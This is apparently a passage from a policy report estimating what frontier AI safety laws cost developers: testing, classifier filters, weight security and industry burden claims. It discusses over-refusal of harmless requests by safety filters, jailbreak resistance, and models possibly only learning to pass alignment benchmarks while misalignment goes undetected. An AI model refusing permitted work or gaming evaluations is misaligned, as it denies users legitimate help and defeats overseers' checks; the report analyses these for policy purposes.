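METR is funded mostly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main workstreams could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In one of these workstreams, METR works with AI companies to regularly assess whether frontier AI poses a significant near-term risk of humans losing control.

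The $5 million is a funding request, not a record of spending. If it paid for one assessment a year at each of five developers, each assessment would cost about $1 million, which happens to match the starting price that *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for its second level of audit. The full cost would be higher, because the $5 million wouldn't include the companies' free tokens and staff time.

Governments also pay for testing. In May 2025, the European Commission invited bids for technical help in assessing systemic risks from general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total value at €9,080,000, which MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) gives as €9 million. This covers six contracts, averaging about €1.5 million each. Five concern particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear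 weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society.

The weapons contract went to a consortium led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models as part of the consortium's work. SecureBio (2026), one of the partners, will develop the biological tests and has an earlier contract for similar work from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

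Taxpayers pay the €9.08 million, which gives the AI Office some ability to check developers' claims. The contractors also have to think through threats and build tests. If the AI Office publishes those tests, developers could use them for free, which could reduce their costs, but they will still have to build or buy their own if it keeps the tests secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

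### Audits without a price

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and nobody has yet had to pay for one. KPMG describes the requirement but doesn't estimate its cost. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

As a rough estimate, two auditors who each spent 30 working days on the documents and interviews would cost $180,000 at $3,000 a day. The company's staff would also have to answer their questions and redact the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* put its first level, which includes some testing of the model, at $300,000 to $600,000. An Illinois audit might therefore cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and nearly all of it would be incremental for a developer that doesn't already hire such an auditor. The price will also depend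 on the developer's framework, since the auditor has more to check when the developer promises more.

California's legislature passed SB 813 in August 2026, which may lead to a market for voluntary verification. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the bill tells a state agency to certify, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that can test frontier models. No verifier has been certified yet, so there is no fee to report. TNW offers the $400,000 in OpenAI credits as a first indication of whether verification is affordable, but this is weak evidence because investigating an incident afterwards is a different job from testing a model before release.

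The price of an audit will depend as much on the number of competent auditors as on the hours of work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on implementing SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". If every large developer needs an auditor in 2028 and only a handful of organisations can do the work, those organisations will be able to charge more than $3,000 a day.

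### Why these prices are not the legal cost

The observed prices differ from a developer's compliance cost in several ways, some of which make them too high and others too low:

| Work | Published amount | Main purpose | What the amount leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaderboard, 2025 | About $40,000 | Research | Staff and engineering |
| Novice biology trial, 2025 | $1.9 million | Research to inform policy | Developers' help with model access |
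| METR's OpenAI investigation, 2026 | About $400,000 in credits | Understanding an incident | The investigators' pay |
| One METR workstream, 2026 | About $5 million requested | Research and risk assessment | Free tokens and companies' staff time |
| EU technical assistance, 2025 tender | €9.08 million | Helping the regulator | Developers' own testing |

Research costs more than routine testing because researchers have to develop the method. The Active Site team had to design and pilot laboratory tasks, obtain ethics approval and work out how to judge the results. METR expects later trials to take less time. A developer repeating the trial at the same size for a regulator could copy the tested design, so it should pay less than $1.9 million.

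Subsidies reduce what developers pay for outside assessments. A developer that asks METR for an assessment pays METR nothing, because donors cover the salaries. This suits both sides while assessments are voluntary and few, but it would be hard to extend to mandatory annual audits of every large developer, and commercial auditors will charge for their work. A developer's gross cost could then rise by several hundred thousand dollars with no change in the work. An estimate that includes the $400,000 in free credits in both OpenAI's costs and the evaluator's counts the same computing twice.

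One test can also serve several laws, so adding up the costs from separate studies of those laws overstates the cost of testing as well as documentation. If three developers split the cost of a $1.9 million trial, each pays about $633,000. If studies of the EU, California and New York laws each counted that full $633,000, their combined total would be $1.9 million per developer, three times what each one spent.

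### Whether current spending buys adequate evidence

These prices are all for current testing, which may fall short of what the law requires. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in an internal risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mostly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

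Their review was fairly light. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it did not write up. However, some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different subject, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. Anthropic then revised the text.

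Anthropic has more money for safety testing than almost any other company that these laws cover. If its evidence is inadequate, a typical developer's current spending is a poor measure of what full compliance with Article 55 would cost. A regulator that required developers to rule out misalignment with confidence would be asking for more than any developer has been shown to achieve, and compliance could cost many times what developers spend today.

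More money and access might not be enough, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had far better access than the October review, including to confidential information. But much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other experts can't check the reasoning.

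In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. An auditor can price a check of a company's records against its framework, since both already exist, but nobody can yet reliably price proving that a model is not misaligned. Part of that cost will be the research needed to find out how to do it.

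## What safeguards and model security cost

When a test suggests that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer has to act on the result, which can cost far more than the test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) may require the developer to add safeguards or restrict the model before going ahead. The official estimates of paperwork and The Future Society's calculation both leave out the cost of the safeguards.

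Filters use computing power on every request, and they sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. Protecting the model's weights from theft takes staff and equipment. Anthropic has published good figures on how much computing power filters use and some on how often harmless requests are refused, but there are hardly any figures on what security costs.

### Computing on every request

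The best-documented safeguard is Anthropic's set of *classifiers*, smaller AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the January 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of *inference*, the computing a model uses to answer requests. It also raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points.

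Both figures describe an improved version that Sharma and colleagues tested only automatically. It refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. An earlier prototype held up against more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, but the 23.7% figure does not apply to it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes that prototype as having high refusal rates and computing costs.

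A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems:

| System | Computing, relative to the previous generation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a costlier one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
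| Final system: a check of the model's internal activity, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of what the previous classifiers cost, not of the cost of running the main model. If the previous classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model, the final system adds about 0.8%. That is close to the overhead of roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives for Claude Opus 4 traffic, although the tests involved different models.

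The saving comes from running the expensive classifier on very little of the traffic:

average cost = cost of first check + share of traffic passed on × cost of second check

In the system with two classifiers, the first check uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second check uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first check accounts for 77% of that because it runs on everything. The final system replaces it with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the two-classifier average.

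Any such percentage also depends on the filter's size relative to the model it guards. Anthropic researchers estimated that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to inference costs. The same filter would add only 5% for a model that cost five times as much to run as Sonnet. Opus 4 is one of Anthropic's more expensive models, so the 1% figure would probably be higher for a cheaper one.

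### The bill for a large service

Suppose a service spends $1 billion a year on inference before it adds any filter. An overhead of 1% costs it $10 million a year, and an overhead of 24% costs $240 million. Both amounts assume that it filters all of its traffic. A developer might instead filter only the models that have crossed a risk threshold:

| Share of inference spending on filtered models | Cost at 1% overhead | Cost at 24% overhead |
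|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $240 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $120 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $24 million |

The probe screens all traffic, and the 1% is already an average over all requests, so the 5.5% of traffic that reaches Anthropic's second check does not belong in this calculation.

Even $10 million is more than six times the €1.41 million (about $1.5 million) that The Future Society estimated as the whole compliance cost for a 10^26 FLOP model. An evaluation costs much the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion, but the cost of filtering grows with use, so a start-up with few customers pays little for it.

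Building the filter is a separate expense. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, which would cost about $257,000 at the $148 an hour Rinehart used for cybersecurity consultants. This figure excludes the researchers' salaries and the attacks on earlier versions, but it is small compared with the $230 million a year the hypothetical service saves by cutting its overhead from 24% to 1%.

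The 1% covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code also requires companies to assess the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and some of these may need their own monitoring. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, "with significant compute cost", whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. If such monitoring added 5%, the hypothetical service would cost another $50 million a year to run.

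A developer can cut the computing bill by making users wait longer. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) measured a small model, of a size often used for filters, on an Nvidia B300 chip. Sharing the chip among sixteen users instead of one cut the energy per token by 65% but tripled the time between tokens. The test measured the model writing text, not checking it. The paper promotes a rival chip, which nobody has manufactured yet, and estimates that it would deliver a filter's verdict 38 to 39 times faster than the B300.

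### Harmless requests refused

Anthropic's two refusal rates are hard to compare directly. The 0.38-point rise came from a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so a few more or fewer would have changed the figure noticeably. The newer figure of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, but in the like-for-like comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. Two of the earlier systems they tried refused even less, but Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in return for lower costs and stronger protection.

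The 0.05% counts every request the system flagged, including any that were dangerous. Most were probably harmless, because very few people ask for help with weapons. For a service that handles 1 billion requests a month, 0.05% is 500,000 refusals. Even if 10,000 of those came from would-be attackers, 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

These mistaken refusals seem cheap for the service as a whole. If it earns $2 billion a year and loses the revenue from each refused request, a refusal rate of 0.05% costs it $1 million a year, and a rate of 0.38% costs $7.6 million. Both amounts are much less than the cost of the computing.

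But the refusals fall mostly on a few groups of customers, such as biologists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic wrote that it had expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A later change cut these diversions by about 85%. If biologists brought in 3% of the hypothetical service's revenue and a third of them left, the service would lose $20 million a year, twice what the 1% filter costs in computing.

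Wrong refusals also cost customers money. Anthropic advises companies that build on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect blocked requests, automatically retry them on an older model and keep a log to spot false positives. The customers' engineers do that work, so its cost doesn't appear in Anthropic's accounts.

The damage to a developer's reputation is harder to estimate in money. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards concerning the development of frontier language models. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. No developer appears to have published an estimate of the revenue it loses to wrong refusals.

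### The security level the EU expects

Filters are useless against someone who has stolen the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without them. The usual scale for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which interviewed security experts from government and AI companies. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) includes the measures of the levels below:

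| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; an elite outside red team |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated weight storage, specialised hardware for all external connections |
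| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, very few permitted suppliers |

The Code has each signatory set its own "Security Goal" and doesn't name one of these levels. The goal specifies the attackers the signatory intends to stop, who must include insiders, and also outsiders who do not work for a state. It must also take account of what the model can do. In its model report, the company explains how far its security follows relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example.

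In practice the minimum looks close to SL3, because RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders. An example safety framework from METR also sets SL3 as the minimum, but it may reflect an earlier draft of the Code.

The Code's list of security measures does not match any single RAND level. It includes periodic integrity tests of staff and, "as appropriate", confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running. RAND introduces both only at SL4, but the Code doesn't require the four independent layers of security that RAND also lists at that level. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can add protection in stages as a model becomes more capable.

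The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which could save some developers a great deal of money. When a company publishes the weights of a more capable model, it can therefore exempt its competitors' weaker models from the commitment. Those competitors may still want to protect their weights for business reasons.

### The missing price of weight security

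Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost a frontier developer to reach SL3 or SL4. RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, but its descriptions of the levels contain no prices.

Some of the cost would be lost productivity. SL4 requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better software for working with the weights could ease the conflict between security and productivity. For example, if tighter controls take up 5% of the working time of 500 researchers, and each researcher costs $400,000 a year, the company loses $10 million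 a year.

The only large dollar figure is Nevo's estimate, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that full-scale data centres at Security Level 5 (SL5) would require "tens of billions in funding". Nevo proposes that the US government own them, so the government, rather than developers, would presumably pay most of this. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires SL5, and RAND concluded in 2024 that it was not yet achievable.

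Cost estimates from other industries can be misleading for model security. RAND's SL3 refers to the top level of a US cybersecurity scheme for defence contractors, and the scheme has official cost estimates. But DefenseScoop reports that the estimates for the two lower levels cover only assessment, certification and a formal statement of compliance, not the security itself.

Staffing is easier to estimate. The Code's list includes a security team that watches for alerts and responds to breaches. Signatories must also check sources including police reports, news and social media for serious incidents involving their models. The Code requires "appropriate" resources for this work but doesn't specify how many staff.

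Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. An employee works about 1,800 hours a year after holidays and sick leave, so each desk needs about five people, who would cost $1 million a year at $200,000 each. A company with separate desks for security alerts, misuse of its models and serious incidents would pay about $3 million a year. A large online service would already employ many of these people, so its additional cost would be lower.

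The added cost of reaching SL3 depends on a company's current security level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4. If that is right, most of them have already paid for the lower levels.

### What developers would buy without the law

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security and requires a large developer only to follow the security measures it describes. Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind's published plan for one class of dangerous models went no further than SL2, and that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for a comparable class. A company that planned for SL2 and carried out its plan could satisfy SB 53. It would have to do more under the EU's Code, which requires planning for insider threats.

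| Measure | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | Other reasons to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | One of eight examples of safeguards | Only if the framework promises them | The developer's own safety policy, reputation |
| Protection of weights | Required, against outsiders and insiders | The developer follows its own description | A thief would have the product |
| Protection of research secrets | Not a specific item | Not a specific item | Keeping a lead over competitors |
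| Security monitoring team | On the list, but the company can use an alternative | Only if the framework promises one | Customers' data, reliable service |

Anthropic published its first classifiers in January 2025, seven months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied. It attributes the later filters on Sonnet 4.5 to its own scaling policy, a voluntary safety framework. The EU duties therefore probably add close to nothing to Anthropic's filter costs, but they could add much more for a competitor that has no filters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices", so at least some developers needed to do more to meet it.

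Developers have a strong but incomplete commercial motive to secure their models. Nevo argues that a developer suffers only part of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model, and that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. RAND researchers found that security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries rested on a similar belief that market forces alone were not enough. Most of the spending that a law adds should therefore go toward preventing attacks that would hurt the public more than the company.

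Some security spending has little to do with these laws. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of security levels for research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can be very valuable to a competitor. The Code's security measures concentrate on model weights, so a company that protects its know-how does so mostly for commercial reasons.

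The same guards, login systems and staff often protect weights, know-how and customers' data, so a company could attribute almost any share of their cost to the AI Act. Asking which staff the company would let go if the Act were repealed gives a better estimate of the incremental cost. If it would keep 28 of its 30 security staff, the Act costs it two salaries, or about $400,000 a year at $200,000 each.

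## What developers and trade groups say about the burden

Only a developer knows how many staff it would let go if legislators repealed a safety law, and developers rarely publish figures like that. They mostly argue that the duties are familiar or excessive, without saying how much they cost. Trade groups do publish cost figures, some very large, but the most widely quoted ones are for other laws.

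### The letters about SB 53

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), jointly opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Their objections, as printed in the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, include no estimate of the hours or money compliance would require.

The groups said the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use were unnecessary. This objection is fairly weak, because SB 53 lets a developer set another reasonable schedule. They also wanted a more flexible deadline for incident reports, because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. Filing an incomplete report and correcting it later takes more work than filing once, though probably only a few days of staff time.

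Their complaint about penalties is partly right. They objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. The fine depends on severity, with $1 million as the maximum, and legislators had already exempted false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But a company with no right to correct violations will pay lawyers to look for mistakes in advance. If a lawyer charging $500 an hour spent 40 extra hours on each of four transparency reports a year, the checking would cost $80,000 annually.

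The groups argued that existing law already protected employees who report dangers from AI, so a whistleblower rule for one industry would only cause confusion. If existing protection is sufficient, the new rule should add little cost beyond the notices to staff and the anonymous reporting channel.

Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It cited its own safety framework and the system cards it publishes with its models, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. The framework and system cards match the bill's two largest writing tasks. Anthropic cited no existing practice like sending incident reports or quarterly summaries to a state office, so that work is probably new, though small.

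Anthropic also warned that, without the law, competition could push developers to "dial back" their safety programmes. If that is right, the law will add more to their costs over time as it prevents cuts they would otherwise make. Anthropic gains if its competitors have to match what it already spends, so its letter is better evidence about its own costs than about theirs.

### New York's sponsors and their opponents

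Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said it would change little for most companies. According to Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, he said the bill would require "even less than what they promised" in voluntary commitments under President Biden and at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. But Bores also said the companies had not kept those commitments. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he complained that they were skipping proper safety checks and releasing models without public safety documents.

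His two claims have different implications for cost. If a company promised a test but never ran it, and RAISE now requires it, the law adds the full cost of that test. RAISE could therefore require less than companies had promised and still cost some of them a good deal.

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores gives the example of a developer that tests for six months, loses customers to one that tests for three, and then cuts its own testing. He points out that Wall Street did not leave New York after the state imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies in 2017. This shows that a rich industry can operate under such rules, but not how much they cost it.

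The bill's opponents didn't estimate what it would cost either. The AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told legislators that the bill would add "layers of busy work" and that developers would probably stop offering advanced models in New York. Transformer found that another group, the American Innovators Network, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state in 2025. That is within the range that Rinehart's hours imply for one developer's first year of compliance at consultants' rates, but it is a poor guide to expected compliance costs because the campaign covered several bills and could benefit many companies.

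The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs that group, argues more broadly that state laws impose costs far beyond the states that pass them and that start-ups suffer most (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*). A start-up often has no general counsel or policy staff, and can't easily pass on its costs or keep its product out of one state. Perault and Ramaswamy also worry that assessing catastrophic risks will take staff away from more routine safety problems.

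Perault and Ramaswamy give no estimate of what a frontier law would cost a developer. They cite a possible cost to local government agencies of hundreds of millions of dollars a year under AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. They also cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. The privacy law applies to almost any business that handles personal data, whereas the version of RAISE they criticised applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Few of those companies would lack legal staff.

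### Who signed the EU Code

On 1 August 2025, Euronews (2025) reported about 26 early signatories to the EU's Code of Practice. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

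Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, mainly for legal reasons. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also predicted it would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe, but did not say what signing would have cost Meta. The company still has to obey the Act and can expect more inspections than the signatories.

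The Commission says that signing the Code reduces a provider's administrative burden compared with proving compliance in other ways. Kaplan and the Commission could both be right, because the Code may require more safety work than the Act strictly does while making compliance cheaper to prove. A company would save money by refusing to sign only if the work it avoided cost more than the extra lawyers and inspections.

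xAI called the parts of the Code that it rejected "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright provisions an overreach, as Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, reported. Yet it accepted the chapter that contains most of the testing, security and reporting. Copyright rules can limit what a developer trains on, which may worry it more than the staff time needed for a safety framework.

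Google signed the whole code but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that slower approvals, departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets could discourage companies from developing models in Europe. The post's figure of €1.4 trillion a year by 2034 is Google's estimate of what AI could add to the European economy, not a compliance cost.

In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor of RAISE, treated the signatures as proof that such rules are workable, arguing that "dozens of major developers" had agreed to them. This overstates the evidence. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, so many of the signatures came from companies with none of the expensive duties. The other signatories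 had to comply with Article 55 whether they signed or not. Their signatures suggest that they found the Code a tolerable way to comply, but don't show that compliance was cheap.

### How much of the work developers already did

The best evidence on existing practice is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It compares the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft with safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta. For most of the measures, documents from at least five companies described something similar.

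The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that many of these practices were not new. It also makes Meta's objection harder to accept in full, since the industry had already described much of what the draft asked for. But the comparison covers the draft, even though it was published a day after the final Code. Stelling and colleagues also say that it does not indicate whether any company complies.

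A passage in a company's document may be a promise rather than a record of work, or may describe much less work than the Code expects. Two developers could both write that outside experts test their models, even if one hires a single specialist for a week and the other hires five in each of four fields.

Cybersecurity is one area where developers' practice seems to have fallen short of the Code's requirements. The European Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that signatories may need time to implement the Code fully, citing the cybersecurity measures as an example. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, had judged the final safety chapter to be far beyond current practice. Safety frameworks and model cards were more clearly existing practice, since several leading developers were already publishing them.

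A measure that some companies already carry out can also add costs for others. Suppose a measure costs $1 million a year and five of 12 developers already carry it out. A law requiring it would add nothing to the costs of those five and $1 million a year to the costs of each of the other seven. The average increase would be about $583,000, but no developer would pay that amount. The seven may pay more than the first five did if they all have to hire from the same small group of specialists.

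*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules, OpenAI explained how its work on safety, security and transparency lined up with the Code. Estimating the Code's incremental cost would also require OpenAI to say what it had changed because of the Code.

### The PerceptIn figure

In a January 2026 opinion article in Fortune, James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt of the law firm Dentons wrote that PerceptIn, a small self-driving company, had budgeted $10,000 to comply with America's AI regulations, but the actual cost was over $344,000 per project. They wrote that the company had closed two months earlier.

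The figure comes from Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*. Weiyue Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Shaoshan Liu its chief executive, so they knew the costs at first hand but also had a stake in how people saw them. They described three projects:

| Place | What PerceptIn paid for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| China | A site for testing vehicles and demonstrating them to regulators | $300,000 a year |
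| A European city | A plan covering 40 risk scenarios, and answers to regulators' questions | $200,000, against a budget of $10,000 |
| Japan | Publicity and other preparation to win officials' confidence | $500,000 over more than two years |

None of the three was in the United States. The $10,000 budget was for the European city, where the actual cost was $200,000. The Fortune article therefore compares one project's budget with an average across projects. The three costs average $333,000, and Wu and Liu do not explain how they reached $344,000, though they may have included other projects.

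Wu and Liu published these costs in January 2023, before the AI Act or SB 53 existed, so no frontier law could have caused them. PerceptIn was seeking permission to run vehicles in public places, which has little to do with training a very large model. Going by the dates in the Fortune article, the company closed around the end of November 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect. The article gives no evidence that compliance costs caused it to close.

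The same article credits "Harvard Kennedy School researchers" with finding that higher compliance costs can turn a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. This finding also comes from Wu and Liu, and the credit is probably due to a version of their article that appeared in Kennedy School Review, a Harvard journal, as *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*. The margins are for a hypothetical company with $2 million in revenue, whose fixed compliance costs triple from $200,000 to $600,000. At $500 million in revenue, where SB 53's full duties begin, the same $400,000 increase would lower the margin by 0.08 percentage points.

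PerceptIn had planned for 20 days of staff time in Europe but used 400, because each answer led regulators to ask more questions. The EU's AI Office can also ask follow-up questions, so a developer that budgets only for its first reply could similarly underestimate the time needed, although a large developer could absorb the cost far more easily.

### Other large figures

Several other amounts in the debate are for laws that do not regulate frontier models, or for many laws at once:

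| Figure | Who published it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17% added to the cost of AI | The 2021 study for the European Commission | High-risk systems, at companies that do none of the required work already |
| Nearly $16,000 a year | Crenshaw and Richards (2025) | California's privacy and cybersecurity rules, for a small business |
| Up to 713,000 lost jobs by 2030 | Crenshaw and Richards | Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, if it applied nationwide |
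| $109,000–$375,000 a year | ACT | The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* | Delays at small technology firms in the EU and the UK |
| $430 million a year | CCIA's *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025) | All EU digital regulations, for one large American company |

The first two amounts also appear in the Fortune article, which calls the 17% an industry estimate. In 2021, CEPS objected to applying the 17% to all AI spending. Crenshaw and Richards work or worked for the US Chamber of Commerce. Their job-loss figures depend on an assumed 1% fall in productivity, which another group had projected for Colorado.

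CCIA's $430 million is the only one of these amounts large enough to matter to a leading developer. Across the five largest American technology companies, it totals about $2.2 billion a year. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) attributes roughly $1 billion of that to the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant platforms, and $750 million to the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. This leaves about $450 million, or $90 million per company, for all other EU digital rules. The AI Act accounts for part of that, and its duties for general-purpose models account for a smaller part. CCIA published the study in July 2025, days before those duties began to apply, so it can't reflect experience of complying with them.

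The study's headline figure is much higher, at up to $97.6 billion a year. That includes $62.5 billion in potential fines and $32.9 billion in lost revenue. Direct compliance costs make up only about 2% of the total.

### Where the industry's case is stronger

The argument that fixed costs burden small companies most is more convincing in the EU than in California, which exempts low-revenue developers from most of its requirements. Morrison Foerster reports that New York's 2026 amendments adopted California's revenue threshold.

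Industry groups disagree about whether small developers should be exempt. Perault and Ramaswamy want lighter burdens on start-ups, while the three trade groups in California complained that SB 53 concentrates on large companies. The trade groups pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that a small company can build a powerful and potentially risky model. Experts Governor Newsom had consulted shared that concern. Covering small developers fully would close that safety gap but impose on them the fixed costs that Andreessen Horowitz warns about.

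Thresholds based on computing will also become outdated, and the AI Alliance says FLOP already is an outdated metric. O'Keefe and Frazier estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same run will cost about $24 million in 2027, and many more companies will be able to afford one. California's revenue threshold would still exempt most newcomers from the heavier duties. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

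The argument about multiple laws has become weaker since 2025. In October of that year, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) warned of a "medley of compliance burdens" and listed differences between SB 53 and the New York bill. The amendments removed several of them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new framework requirements and the definition of catastrophic risk as copied from California:

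| Rule | California | New York bill, 2025 | New York after the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the full duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue above $500 million |
| Harm to people that the law targets | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | Same as California |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
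| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | Lower than in the 2025 bill |

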